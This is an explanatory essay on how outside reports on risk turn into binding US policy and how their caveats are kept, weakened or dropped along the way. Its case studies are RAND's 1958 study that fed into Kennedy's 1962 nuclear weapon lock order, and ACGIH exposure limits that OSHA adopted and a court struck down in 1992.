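# How outside reports on risk become binding government policy, and what happens to their caveats

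## What counts as an outside report, a binding rule and a caveat

Governments regulate many risks with numbers and duties that outsiders proposed first. A research contractor, a campaign group, a professional association or a panel of academics studies a danger and publishes recommendations, and a president, an agency or a legislature later turns part of them into a binding rule. In 1958 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that then worked mostly for the US Air Force, studied how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident, and an order to put locks on weapons came a few years later. American limits on workplace chemicals and the 1996 law on pesticides in food developed in a similar way. Since 2023, proposals about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have also entered statutes and executive orders.

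Careful authors state the limits of what they recommend, such as that an estimate is rough or that a finding holds only for large factories. A rule is usually much shorter than the report behind it and has to specify what people must do, so its drafters must decide, knowingly or not, what happens to each limit.

An outside report here means a document on a risk written by people who do not have the power to make the rule, whether or not a government requested or paid for it. A RAND study funded by the Air Force counts, and so does the work of a panel appointed by a governor who is free to ignore its advice. An agency's analysis for a rule it will issue itself does not count.

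### Who writes them, and what they want

In Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, the political scientist James McGann sorts American think tanks largely by who pays them and who picks their questions. Contract research organisations such as RAND and the Urban Institute work mainly for government agencies. The client has a large say in the agenda and receives a report that the public may never see. These organisations want officials to use their work and commission more of it, but clients have preferences about the answer. In McGann's example, the US Agency for International Development sponsored a 1995 study of its own programmes in South Africa. The researchers concluded that the programmes deferred too often to the ruling party and so stunted civil society. The agency refused to release the study until that conclusion was removed.

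Independent academic think tanks are funded by foundations, companies and private donors. Their researchers choose many of the questions, though funders increasingly help choose them, and they hope to shift the direction of policy over years. Advocacy groups want a particular decision soon. They write short papers on whatever officials are debating that month, and McGann thinks this gives them an edge with readers who have no time for monographs. The categories overlap, as RAND has broadened its funding and many newer organisations mix the types.

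Professional associations may not want governments to adopt their reports as binding rules. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is, despite its name, a private scientific association. Its committees review published studies and set Threshold Limit Values, exposure levels at which they believe nearly all workers can work day after day without harm. In the 2002 *TLV/BEI Position Statement*, ACGIH's board asked regulators to treat these values as scientific opinion. It said regulators could use them as an input but should not adopt them as standards without separate work on matters such as whether industry could meet them.

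Officials create the expert panels that advise them, and in the United States a statute governs the relationship. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), these committees are "advisory only", and the responsible official decides. When Congress creates a committee by law, it must require a fair balance of viewpoints and guard against undue influence from whoever appoints the members. If a presidential committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate has one year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction, but does not have to adopt the recommendations. The Act does not cover committees created by the National Academy of Sciences or state panels that advise state officials, so these rules do not apply to a governor's panel on AI. It is harder to generalise about what a panel wants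 from officials, since its members may disagree and the report is often a compromise among them.

### From speech to statute

Officials respond to reports in texts that differ widely in legal force. A speech binds nobody, and guidance carries somewhat more weight. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes the two main forms of guidance: interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads a law, and policy statements, in which it announces how it intends to use its discretion. Guidance generally isn't binding, although lawyers agree on this more readily for policy statements than for interpretive rules. Companies can still feel pressure to comply with it.

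Courts look beyond a document's label to its effects when deciding whether it is binding. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review guidance on mining permits from the Environmental Protection Agency, because state authorities could ignore it and the agency could not base an enforcement action on it. The same court did review the agency's guidance on air-pollution monitoring, even though it carried the usual disclaimer that it was not binding. State authorities had to act on that guidance, which would affect companies that needed permits.

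A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or industry, sometimes made at a government's request. It may change behaviour more than guidance does. A company that breaks it violates no rule about the risk itself, though it may face other claims, for example that it deceived its customers.

Binding policy is any statute, regulation, executive directive or military order that someone is legally or officially obliged to follow. A text becomes binding through its issuer's authority and, for statutes and regulations, through the procedure that produced it.

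Directives come from the top of the executive branch. A president's order has legal force only if it rests on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). The document's title makes little difference, since a memorandum or a proclamation can have the same force. A later president can generally revoke any of them, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of those that rest on power it delegated.

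A regulation also draws on delegated power, but the agency normally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone with standing can then challenge it in court. A statute needs a vote of the legislature and, as a rule, an executive's signature. (European usage differs. An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is legislation that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU pass, so it sits closer to an American statute.)

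Mistakes are harder to undo in a regulation than in guidance, and harder still in a statute. An agency can withdraw guidance quickly, but to change a regulation it must usually go through notice and comment again, and only another legislative vote can amend a statute. If a report recommends another review in two years, ignoring that recommendation matters less in guidance than in a statute.

### Five routes into law

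Reports have reached the binding texts by at least five routes, and a single proposal can take more than one.

- Commissioned advice turned into a directive: officials ask for a study, then order their subordinates to carry out what its authors recommend.
- Incorporation by reference: a law or regulation names an outside document and so makes its contents binding.
- Public campaign followed by statute: a group publishes a report to win over the press and voters, and the legislature acts.
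- Voluntary practice later required by law: companies take up a proposal by choice, and lawmakers afterwards make it compulsory.
- Expert panel followed by a bill: a government convenes experts, and a legislator drafts a bill from their findings.

Incorporation by reference is the only one of these in which the outside text itself becomes law. A federal agency can require a technical test method, for example, by naming the publication in its regulation instead of reprinting it. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018), the named material then has the force of law, as if the agency had printed it in full. Agencies can do this only in regulations, not in guidance.

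Two of the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) directly affect caveats. First, the agency's wording must make clear to readers that the publication is a requirement, even if it was published as a guideline. Second, the approval covers only one edition, so if a later edition tightens a limit or adds a warning, the law stays the same until the agency amends its regulation.

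### Five kinds of caveat

A caveat is a statement in a report that limits a claim or a recommendation. Stock disclaimers, such as a line that the views are the authors' own, are not caveats because they limit nothing in the argument. The examples here use an invented report that studies fires from electric-bicycle batteries in apartment buildings and recommends a maximum of four batteries in any one room.

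Some caveats express uncertainty about how big a danger is, but not about whether it exists, as in "Our estimate of forty fires a year could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction."

Another kind of caveat limits a finding's scope, because a figure can be sound for the cases studied and wrong for others. An example is, "We examined only buildings of more than six storeys, and our results may not hold for houses."

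Conditions on use restrict who may apply a finding or for what purpose, as in "Only a qualified fire engineer should apply the four-battery limit to a particular building."

One kind of caveat is the need for companion measures, where a report warns that its proposal works only alongside something else, for example, "The limit will achieve little in rooms without a smoke alarm."

The need for review puts a date on the advice: "Battery chemistry is changing, and someone should recalculate this limit within three years."

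Real documents mix these kinds of caveat. ACGIH's *TLV/BEI Policy Statement* sets a condition on use by reserving the association's exposure values for people trained in industrial hygiene. ACGIH's *Public Affairs and Communication Policy* (2022) also calls for companion work, an analysis of the available control options and the technical and economic factors before a government adopts the values.

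### Tracing a caveat from report to rule

The method is to list the caveats in the outside report and look for each one in the rule. Each caveat gets one of four marks. It is *kept* if the rule states it in much the same terms. It is *turned into a number or duty* if the drafters built it into what people must do, often as a safety factor, a number by which regulators tighten a limit to allow for what they do not know. It is *weakened* if it survives only in a softer form or in a non-binding part, such as the explanatory preamble to a regulation, and *dropped* if it does not appear at all.

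Suppose a city's fire commissioner reads the battery report and issues this regulation: "No person may keep more than two batteries in one room of a residential building of more than six storeys. The owner must fit a smoke alarm in that room. The commissioner may review this limit from time to time." The commissioner explains in the preamble that the limit is two rather than four because nobody knows how many fires to expect.

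| Caveat in the report | What the regulation contains | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate may be wrong by a factor of three | Limit of two in place of four, with the reason in the preamble | Turned into a number |
| Only buildings of more than six storeys | The same restriction | Kept |
| Only a fire engineer should apply the limit | Nothing | Dropped |
| Little use without a smoke alarm | Owner must fit an alarm | Turned into a duty |
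| Recalculate within three years | Commissioner "may" review the limit | Weakened |

The first row depends on the preamble, because without it a reader could not tell whether the commissioner halved the limit out of caution or as part of a deal with the landlords. The marks describe only the texts and should not be read as blame. The commissioner may have dropped the condition about the engineer because the city employs only two engineers, or because later evidence had made the condition unnecessary.

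The comparison should also include earlier drafts of the report and the bill, where they survive. In the South African case, the client insisted on removing a conclusion before the study was published, and a reader who started from the published text would not have known. Bills change between introduction and signature, so a caveat can be added in one draft and removed in the next.

### Why resemblance and timing are not enough

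A table like this one assumes that the rule came from the report. That link is called uptake here, meaning the use of a report's proposal, number or wording in an official text, shown by documents and not only by resemblance. The best evidence is an official text that names the report, as every incorporation by reference must. The next best is a memo, letter or hearing record in which an official connects the two. Shared wording is weaker evidence, unless the phrase or figure is so unusual that two people are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

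A rule can resemble a report without being based on it. An accident in the news can prompt both, or both may borrow from the same earlier paper. Timing is even weaker evidence of influence. If a report appears in March and a bill in June, the report may have prompted the bill, or the sponsor may have been drafting it since the previous autumn and welcomed some support. With contract research, the order of events can even suggest the reverse of what happened, since an agency that already leans towards a decision can commission the study that recommends it.

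Citations are good evidence that officials use outside reports, but they don't show why. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, a working paper by Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), mapped citations among about two million US policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Of the roughly 81,000 documents that government bodies had cited, those that drew on scientific publications came most often from think tanks, while the rest came mostly from governments. Kim and colleagues also found that congressional committees cite left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. A citation could mean that committee members learned from a source they trust or that they wanted support for a position they already held.

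The surviving record also varies with the type of rule. Agencies publish their proposed regulations and usually explain them, which gives researchers a lot of evidence. A presidential order commonly goes through three or more drafts and as many rounds of comment among agencies, as Richards describes, but little of that has to be made public. Statutes seldom cite sources, so researchers have to find the link to a report in hearings, committee analyses and sponsors' statements.

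Proof of uptake does not establish influence. A report influenced officials if they would have acted differently, or later, without it. Documents can settle this only if someone recorded what the officials were planning before they read the report.

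## RAND's 1958 study of accidental nuclear detonation and the order to lock weapons

On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to putting locks on all the nuclear weapons it had stationed with NATO commands. He did so in National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). A permissive link, now usually called a permissive action link or PAL, keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. RAND had suggested locks in October 1958, in research memorandum RM-2251. Kennedy's order clearly resembles that suggestion, but it came almost four years later, and other people were working on the same problem.

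### What RAND proposed

The design of the weapons had just changed. In early bombs the nuclear material came in a capsule that crews could keep apart from the rest. Around the start of 1957 the United States began producing sealed-pit weapons, which had the material built in. From then on, as Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explained, a weapon in storage contained everything it needed to detonate. (Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, so he was writing the history of his own workplace.)

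The RAND study's lead author, Fred Charles Iklé, was concerned with both accidents and people who might set off a weapon on purpose. Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* reprints what appears to be his later recollection that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have access to a weapon. He also wrote that deterrence could hold off an enemy but could not prevent an accident or dissuade a madman.

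Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors. Stevens calls Iklé's idea of a lock sealed inside the warhead perhaps the first conception of a permissive action link (PAL). The sensors are switches that close only under the forces of a real launch or bomb drop, so a technician who connects the wrong wires on the ground cannot complete the arming circuit. The memorandum also dealt with the people who handled weapons, and Stevens credits it with helping to bring about the military's Human Reliability Program, which covers people in posts critical to safety.

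Air Force officers already knew about much of the danger. In January 1958, nine months before RAND's memorandum, an Air Force safety group reviewed a missile warhead. In a stock paragraph in its proceedings, the group wrote that anyone who understood the circuits and had a little equipment, a little time and the intent could detonate this warhead or any other it had examined. It proposed to rely on physical security. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, reacted forcefully and had sensing switches added to the design, with conversion kits due to the Air Force by August 1959. His colleague Don Cotter had argued for this type of switch since about 1955. Iklé was therefore supporting work on sensors that others had begun, and his own contribution is easier to see in the locks.

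Sandia staff called the sensors "goofproofers", and according to the National Security Archive (2022), which published Stevens's history, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The Air Force safety group still endorsed the sensors. The Army never accepted the need for them, and one of its project officers argued that they might interfere with the warhead during re-entry. Stevens wrote that Iklé's memorandum drew national attention to the risk and supported the laboratories' research on better hardware.

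### What a clean record could show

Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident or without authority. An officer in 1958 could fairly have asked why a force that had never had such a detonation needed more precautions, and nobody could have answered with a measured accident rate. Carl Carlson, who was preparing a safety study at Sandia and was in contact with Iklé, reviewed the earlier accidents. He found too little data, no deep understanding of what had happened, and no channel for informing Sandia's engineers of future accidents.

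A textbook calculation, not taken from RAND's memorandum, shows how little could be concluded from the clean record. Suppose each handling of a weapon independently carries the same small probability p of a detonation. The chance of no detonation in N handlings is then (1 − p)^N. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

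After 10,000 safe handlings, the rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 50,000 handlings a year would lead to about 15 detonations.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. An engineer who knows that several independent switches must all fail has good reason to think so. But the assumptions can also make the estimate too low. Experience with capsule weapons is poor evidence about sealed-pit weapons, as is experience in American depots about allied bases during a crisis. Deliberate acts by disturbed people also do not occur at a fixed random rate.

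The ceiling is more worrying if one counts accidents instead of routine handling. Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* (1962) that some readers took comfort from the military's fail-safe techniques, while others pointed to 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear detonation. With N = 50, the ceiling is 6%, so that count alone could not rule out a nuclear explosion in about one of every 17 failures.

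Close calls add information that the count leaves out. When a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its two bombs went through nearly its whole arming sequence as it fell. Sandia's engineers concluded that one switch, still in its safe position, had prevented a detonation. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett recommends studying such cases closely because nuclear accidents are too rare for standard statistical methods.

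Sandia had also issued a 1957 report on how much risk of accidental detonation the country should accept. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman describes its premise, which he does not necessarily share, that accidental detonations should cause about as many American deaths a year as natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. A few years without a detonation could not show that the weapons met such a target.

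### How locks reached the White House

The case for locks became more urgent as the United States placed weapons with allied forces. Americans formally kept control of these weapons, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected the arrangements in Europe and still doubted that control. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) describes a closed session on 20 February 1961 about the Jupiter missiles in Italy, which nobody could fire without a key held by an American officer. Representative Chet Holifield objected that the Italians would only have to hit the officer with a blackjack to take the key.

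Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled with the committee. By his later account, he saw a lone sentry guarding armed aircraft and afterwards asked engineers at Sandia for a lock, and they built a prototype.

Kennedy's new administration took up the subject at once. The State Department's *List of Documents* includes a conversation on 21 February 1961 about the safety and stability of nuclear weapons. The participants were Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and three men named Wohlstetter, Owen and Stern. This was probably Albert Wohlstetter, RAND's best-known strategist. If so, someone from RAND discussed weapon safety with Wiesner fifteen months before Wiesner wrote his paper on locks. It is unknown whether either man mentioned Iklé's memorandum.

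The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes a presidential memorandum of 6 April that year on securing NATO's weapons against unauthorised use. In July a legal adviser, in the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), welcomed a paper by Stern on the custody and control of those weapons. On 31 August, as the Berlin crisis grew, Kennedy asked a Defense Department task force under General Earle Partridge to give the same problem urgent attention, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reposts a National Security Archive collection. Members of the Joint Committee also kept up the pressure, asking whether the United States had legally lost possession of the bombs it hung on allied fighter-bombers.

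Kennedy cited Wiesner's memorandum in the 1962 order but no RAND study, so the evidence for RAND's influence is Stevens's testimony, the probable meeting with Wohlstetter and the similarity of the ideas. Together these make it likely that Iklé helped to put locks on the agenda early, but they do not show that Kennedy would have acted differently without him. Carlson's study at Sandia had also suggested a lock, a locked cap over the connector that carries signals into the warhead, though Carlson knew Iklé, so his study was not fully independent. The Joint Committee's inspection, the laboratories' hardware and the Berlin crisis better explain why the order came when it did and why it concerned NATO.

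### From Wiesner's paper to Kennedy's order

Wiesner sent Kennedy his review on 29 May 1962. He wrote that a lock might serve four purposes: to stop a disturbed individual, to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis or a battle, and to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought that existing measures gave some protection against disturbed individuals. Protection against seizure would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and no such device was ready.

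He then set out five programmes. The narrowest would cost $2.9 million and cover the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. The three middle programmes extended the locks to the other weapons assigned to allied forces and then to most American weapons committed to NATO. Kennedy chose the widest, which added American weapons based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost about $23.4 million and take until August 1964.

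Wiesner worked for the president, so his paper is not an outside report in the sense used here. But it is the closest source for the order, and readers can check whether its reservations appear in Kennedy's text.

| Wiesner's reservation | Kennedy's order | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The available equipment leaves something to be desired | Urgent research on more advanced devices | Turned into a duty |
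| Legal and political questions of control are outside the review | The Secretary of Defense should consult the State Department on political problems | Turned into a duty, in part |
| All future weapons should have an electronic lock built in | Research on whether advanced devices are feasible and desirable | Weakened |
| The programme has no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett | "All nuclear weapons" in NATO commands, with no exception | Dropped |
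| Different purposes need different locks | No purpose given | Dropped |

Wiesner explained that the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, was especially hard to lock because of its size and its possible position near the front. The gap mattered because troops at the front were also the most likely to face a choice between firing and losing their weapon. The two "dropped" marks are less serious than they look, because Kennedy attached Wiesner's paper to the order, and everyone who received the order could read the reservations.

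Kennedy's order applied only to weapons in the NATO commands, which left out the long-range bombers and missiles based in the United States. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) sped up the NATO work that March. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August officials postponed a decision on the Minuteman, the new intercontinental missile, until they had a feasibility report.

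### Rules for people took a separate route

The order contains no rule on how many people must be present at a weapon or who is fit to handle one. The Defense Department had already begun to address those questions in Directive 5030.15 of June 1960. The directive required safety studies of every nuclear weapon system and safety rules that the president would approve. It also required the services to have "positive measures" against both accidental and deliberate unauthorised arming or launch.

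Stevens thought that the standard on deliberate acts addressed Iklé's main concern, but he traced most of the directive to the Air Force safety group, which had completed about 70 studies by then. He also gave Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, an early member of that group, much of the credit for the Human Reliability Program and the two-man rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon. Rawlings had argued that hardware could not make weapons safe enough without disciplined people. Sandia recommended the two-man rule together with coded controls in October 1961, and Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for setting weapon safety rules in November 1963. RAND's concern with people therefore did reach binding policy, but Iklé was one of several contributors to that result.

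### The dispute over the zeros

Wiesner had pointed out that any level of command could hold the code for a lock. In an emergency, even the American custodian beside the weapon could hold it, which would leave the weapon as ready to use, and as weakly controlled, as it was before. A lock protects very little if everyone near it knows the code, and critics later claimed this had happened with the Minuteman missile.

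Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the locks to all zeros, in a passage quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The launch checklist required his crew to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. Blair believed that his commanders worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying an authorised one. In a statement to Congress that the press reported in January 2014, the Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile.

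Blair described a procedure he had carried out himself, though he published his account decades later. The Air Force has better access to the records but an obvious interest in the answer. Launch checklists from those years could settle the question. Even if Blair was right, the Strategic Air Command did not break Kennedy's 1962 order, which applied only to weapons in NATO commands.

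## A professional association's exposure limits and US workplace law

Historians have to piece together RAND's link to Kennedy's order, which did not mention RAND, but the link is certain for workplace chemicals because a federal regulation named the outside document by title and year. The document was a booklet in which a private association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), listed exposure limits for several hundred substances. In the same booklet, the association recommended that governments keep these limits out of their regulations. Three years later, almost the whole list was federal law, and most of the limits are still in force.

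### The 1968 list and its preface

Most of the Threshold Limit Values in ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values of Air-borne Contaminants for 1968* (1968) are averages over a working day of seven or eight hours. The value for acetonitrile, an industrial solvent, was 40 parts per million (ppm), so a worker who breathed 50 ppm all morning and 30 ppm all afternoon would be exactly at the limit. For fast-acting substances, the association's committee set ceilings that the concentration should never exceed.

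The association wrote in the preface that the values were guides and "should not be regarded as fine lines between safe and dangerous concentrations". It wanted them "interpreted and applied only by persons trained in this field", meaning industrial hygiene, the measurement and control of hazards at work. These warnings were needed because people differ in susceptibility, so a few workers could fall ill at or below a value, and because someone had to adjust the values for work in great heat or with long overtime.

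The evidence was uneven too. Some values protected against disease and others only against irritation, and the committee had based 24% of them on analogy with similar chemicals. A companion volume, the *Documentation*, gave the basis for each value. The association considered it essential for anyone using the list, but the current edition was out of print when the booklet appeared.

The preface also excluded several uses, including ranking chemicals by toxicity, controlling community air pollution, and proving or disproving that someone had an occupational disease. The recommendation against use in regulations appeared in a paragraph headed "Legislative Code". The association evidently expected some governments to ignore it, because it added that those governments should preserve the intent of the preface and provide for keeping the list current.

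### Two steps into law

The first step applied only to government contractors. Under the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act, the Labor Department regulated working conditions at companies that supplied the federal government. OSHRC's *Senco Products, Inc* (1982), a decision of the commission that hears employers' challenges to workplace safety citations, quotes the department's rule. The rule required contractors to avoid exposures above the concentrations in the 1968 booklet or provide protective equipment. The department incorporated the booklet by reference, except for some substances for which it used other limits.

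Congress then passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covered private employers generally and led to the creation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). To give the new agency rules quickly, Section 6(a) of the Act required the Secretary of Labor to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards within two years, unless a standard would not improve safety. He could do this without a public hearing or a comment period. ACGIH's list qualified as an existing federal standard because it was already in the Walsh-Healey rule, so the limits adopted for federal contractors largely became the limits for the rest of American industry.

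OSHA published the first version of what it calls permissible exposure limits (PELs) on 29 May 1971, with values from ACGIH's 1970 booklet. In August it issued a revised text that did not mention ACGIH and took most of its numbers from the 1968 list. OSHA probably returned to the older figures because Section 6(a) did not allow it to change the substance of the standards it adopted.

### The caveats in the regulation

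Few of the association's warnings reached the August text, even though both of its fallback conditions were about exactly this situation.

| Caveat in the 1968 booklet | OSHA's regulation | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values are guides, not "fine lines" | Employers must keep exposures within the listed values | Dropped |
| Only trained people should apply the values | A qualified person must approve protective equipment, but need not interpret the limits | Weakened |
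| Consider the combined effect of several substances | A compulsory formula for mixtures | Turned into a duty |
| Make an exception for substances whose effects do not add up | Nothing | Dropped |
| Keep the list current | No provision for updates | Dropped |

An enforcement case shows what the exception for mixtures was worth. To apply the formula, an employer divides the concentration of each substance by its own limit and adds the results:

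E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Each substance's concentration in the air is divided by its limit, and the total of these fractions may not exceed 1. In May 1979 an OSHA inspector examined a Senco Products workplace where employees were breathing methyl ethyl ketone, xylene and acetone. The 1968 limits for these solvents were 200, 100 and 1,000 ppm. If the air had contained, to use invented readings, 100, 40 and 300 ppm, each reading would have been well below its limit, but the total would have been 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, which breaks the rule. Adding the fractions makes sense if the three solvents harm the body in the same way. If each affected a different organ, adding them would overstate the danger, and ACGIH had allowed for this in its appendix.

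Senco argued that OSHA had unlawfully made advisory values compulsory and had dropped the exception. OSHRC rejected the first argument, relying on a federal appeals court that had called the values' advisory origin irrelevant. The Walsh-Healey rule had already made them compulsory, so OSHA did not change their legal status in 1971. On the exception, the commission largely agreed with Senco. It held that the Walsh-Healey rule had incorporated the whole booklet, including its appendices, and that OSHA had no power to make the standard stricter when copying it. OSHA therefore could not enforce the formula against substances whose effects do not add up, and the commission sent the case back to determine whether the effects of the three substances at issue did. Its chairman dissented because he thought the Walsh-Healey rule had never covered mixtures.

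The exception had therefore remained law, although it was missing from the regulation. OSHA had omitted it when copying the numbers, but naming the booklet had preserved it. An employer who read only the regulation would not have known about the exception.

Officials also used the values outside the workplace, in national air pollution policy, although the 1968 preface had ruled out that use. *The role of threshold limit values in U.S. air pollution policy* (Robinson and Paxman, 1992) traces the values' role in that policy during the 1980s.

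### How the limits froze

ACGIH's committee reviewed its values every year, but OSHA could use the quick procedure for only two years. After that, it had to follow section 6(b) of the Act, which requires the usual notice and comment, plus a public hearing if anyone asks for one. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court held that before setting a standard, OSHA must also find that existing exposures pose a significant risk to health. By 1988 the agency had completed only 24 standards for particular substances.

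ACGIH updated its limits much faster than OSHA did. Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, an environmental advocacy newsletter, counted 234 values that ACGIH lowered over about twenty years and 168 that it added. The newsletter was critical of OSHA, but the agency's own figures support the same conclusion. In 1988, OSHA identified more than 400 substances for which ACGIH recommended a new or stricter limit.

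Congress let OSHA adopt exposure limits in 1971 without any fresh evidence, but changing a limit later required a full scientific and economic case. Other numbers written into rules can also become outdated, including the compute thresholds in recent AI laws, which depend on how much computing a developer used to train a model. OSHA's problem was worse because hundreds of limits were becoming outdated at once, and the agency could update only a few at a time.

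### Company influence on the values

OSHA's obvious remedy was to adopt ACGIH's newer values. As it prepared to do so, two independent consultants questioned how the association had set them. In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed the 1986 edition of the *Documentation* and judged that unpublished communications from companies had been important for 89 substances and the sole basis for another 15, a total of 104 out of fewer than 600. In 1985 the New Jersey Department of Health, which was preparing its own chemical fact sheets, had asked ACGIH and the companies for copies of references on 67 substances. Castleman and Ziem reanalysed the results of that request and searched committee files held by a government institute, but they found written copies of far less than half of the unpublished material. ACGIH's board refused them access to its committee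 minutes.

Castleman and Ziem also found that company employees had drafted values for their employers' own products. A Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson, had primary responsibility for vinyl chloride, and a DuPont hygienist, James Morgan, for several DuPont chemicals. Hervey Elkins, a longtime committee member from Massachusetts, complained in a 1975 letter that industry representatives often recommended values far above the levels at which their own plants took action.

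These assignments began in 1970, so they cannot explain the 1968 list. Companies had some influence on that list, though it is harder to measure. Of the 15 substances whose limits were supported only by company data, at least two were already on it: MAPP, a gas mixture for which Dow supplied data in 1964, and ethyl amyl ketone, for which Shell supplied data in 1958 and 1965. In February 1968 the Industrial Hygiene Foundation, an industry body, also held a workshop to improve contact between companies and the committee.

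The committee had few alternatives because companies held most of the data on exposure and illness, and no law made them share it. The committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, called the chemical industry's contributions "pathetic" in 1969 and pressed for more. Company data may be sound, but outsiders could not check a value if nobody could produce the study behind it.

Stokinger and Elkins each replied in the journal that had published the criticism. The main defence of the values was that they had worked in practice. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) quoted a former chairman of the committee who maintained that workers exposed at or below the values had not suffered serious harm. They tested this claim against the studies the committee had cited. From the 1976 *Documentation* they extracted 158 sets of data that gave both an exposure and the share of people affected.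 Where exposure was at or below the limit, most of the studies showed adverse effects. The limits also correlated more closely with the exposures measured in the studies than with harm. Roach and Rappaport concluded that many values reflected what industry could already achieve.

That result is more damaging than the count of unpublished letters because it concerns the values themselves. However, it applies only to the listed substances with usable human data, and some of the effects were mild, such as irritation.

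According to Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, the association later removed citations to unpublished company communications from new editions of its documentation for exposure limits. If a limit stayed the same, this made its origin harder to trace. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) now directs the committee to rely on peer-reviewed literature whenever possible.

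### The 1989 update and the court

In June 1988 OSHA proposed to revise its limits in a single rulemaking, reasoning that going substance by substance would take decades and never catch up with new chemicals. ACGIH's list determined the scope. OSHA left out 42 substances because ACGIH had no limits for them, even though the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's own research institute, had recommended limits for all 42.

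The final rule of January 1989 covered 428 substances. OSHA lowered the limits for 212 and set limits for 164 substances it had not regulated before. OSHA (1993) reported that it left the limits for another 51 unchanged and raised one. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, both sued. The industry groups objected to the number of substances and the short time for comment, initially 47 days. The AFL-CIO thought many of the limits were too weak and saw no reason to give employers four years to comply. On 7 July 1992, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit ruled for both in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (available on Justia). The court allowed OSHA to put many substances in one rule, but required it to support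 each limit with its own evidence, as it would in a separate rulemaking.

OSHA had not adequately justified most of its limits. It had usually summarised studies of a substance and then announced a limit, without estimating the risk at existing exposures or explaining why it had chosen that number. Its limit for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. For aluminium welding fumes it cited no studies at all. Other limits looked too lax. OSHA calculated that its limit for vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, would still allow 40 extra deaths among every 1,000 workers exposed over their working lives, but said only that it lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis.

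The judges also examined OSHA's use of safety factors. If a small study finds no harm at 100 ppm, for example, a regulator might divide by ten and set the limit at 10 ppm, in case the study missed something. OSHA said it had chosen a suitable factor for each substance but did not explain how. The court accepted that an agency may make cautious assumptions if reputable science supports them, but it doubted that the benzene decision allowed OSHA to set limits below what the evidence supported. It also would not accept an unexplained factor, so a regulator who wants to build uncertainty into a limit has to document that uncertainty first.

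The court struck down all 428 limits, including those nobody had specifically challenged. Margaret Seminario, the AFL-CIO's safety director, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the reasoning "was not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She would have kept the uncontested limits and sent only the others back to OSHA. Her remedy would have left more workers protected in the meantime. But the court had found the same fault throughout the rule, so the uncontested limits lacked the necessary evidence too.

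OSHA returned to enforcing the 1971 limits on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. The 164 newly regulated substances were left with no limits. The 1971 limits had never had to meet the test that the 1989 limits failed, because section 6(a) had exempted them from it.

### The limits today

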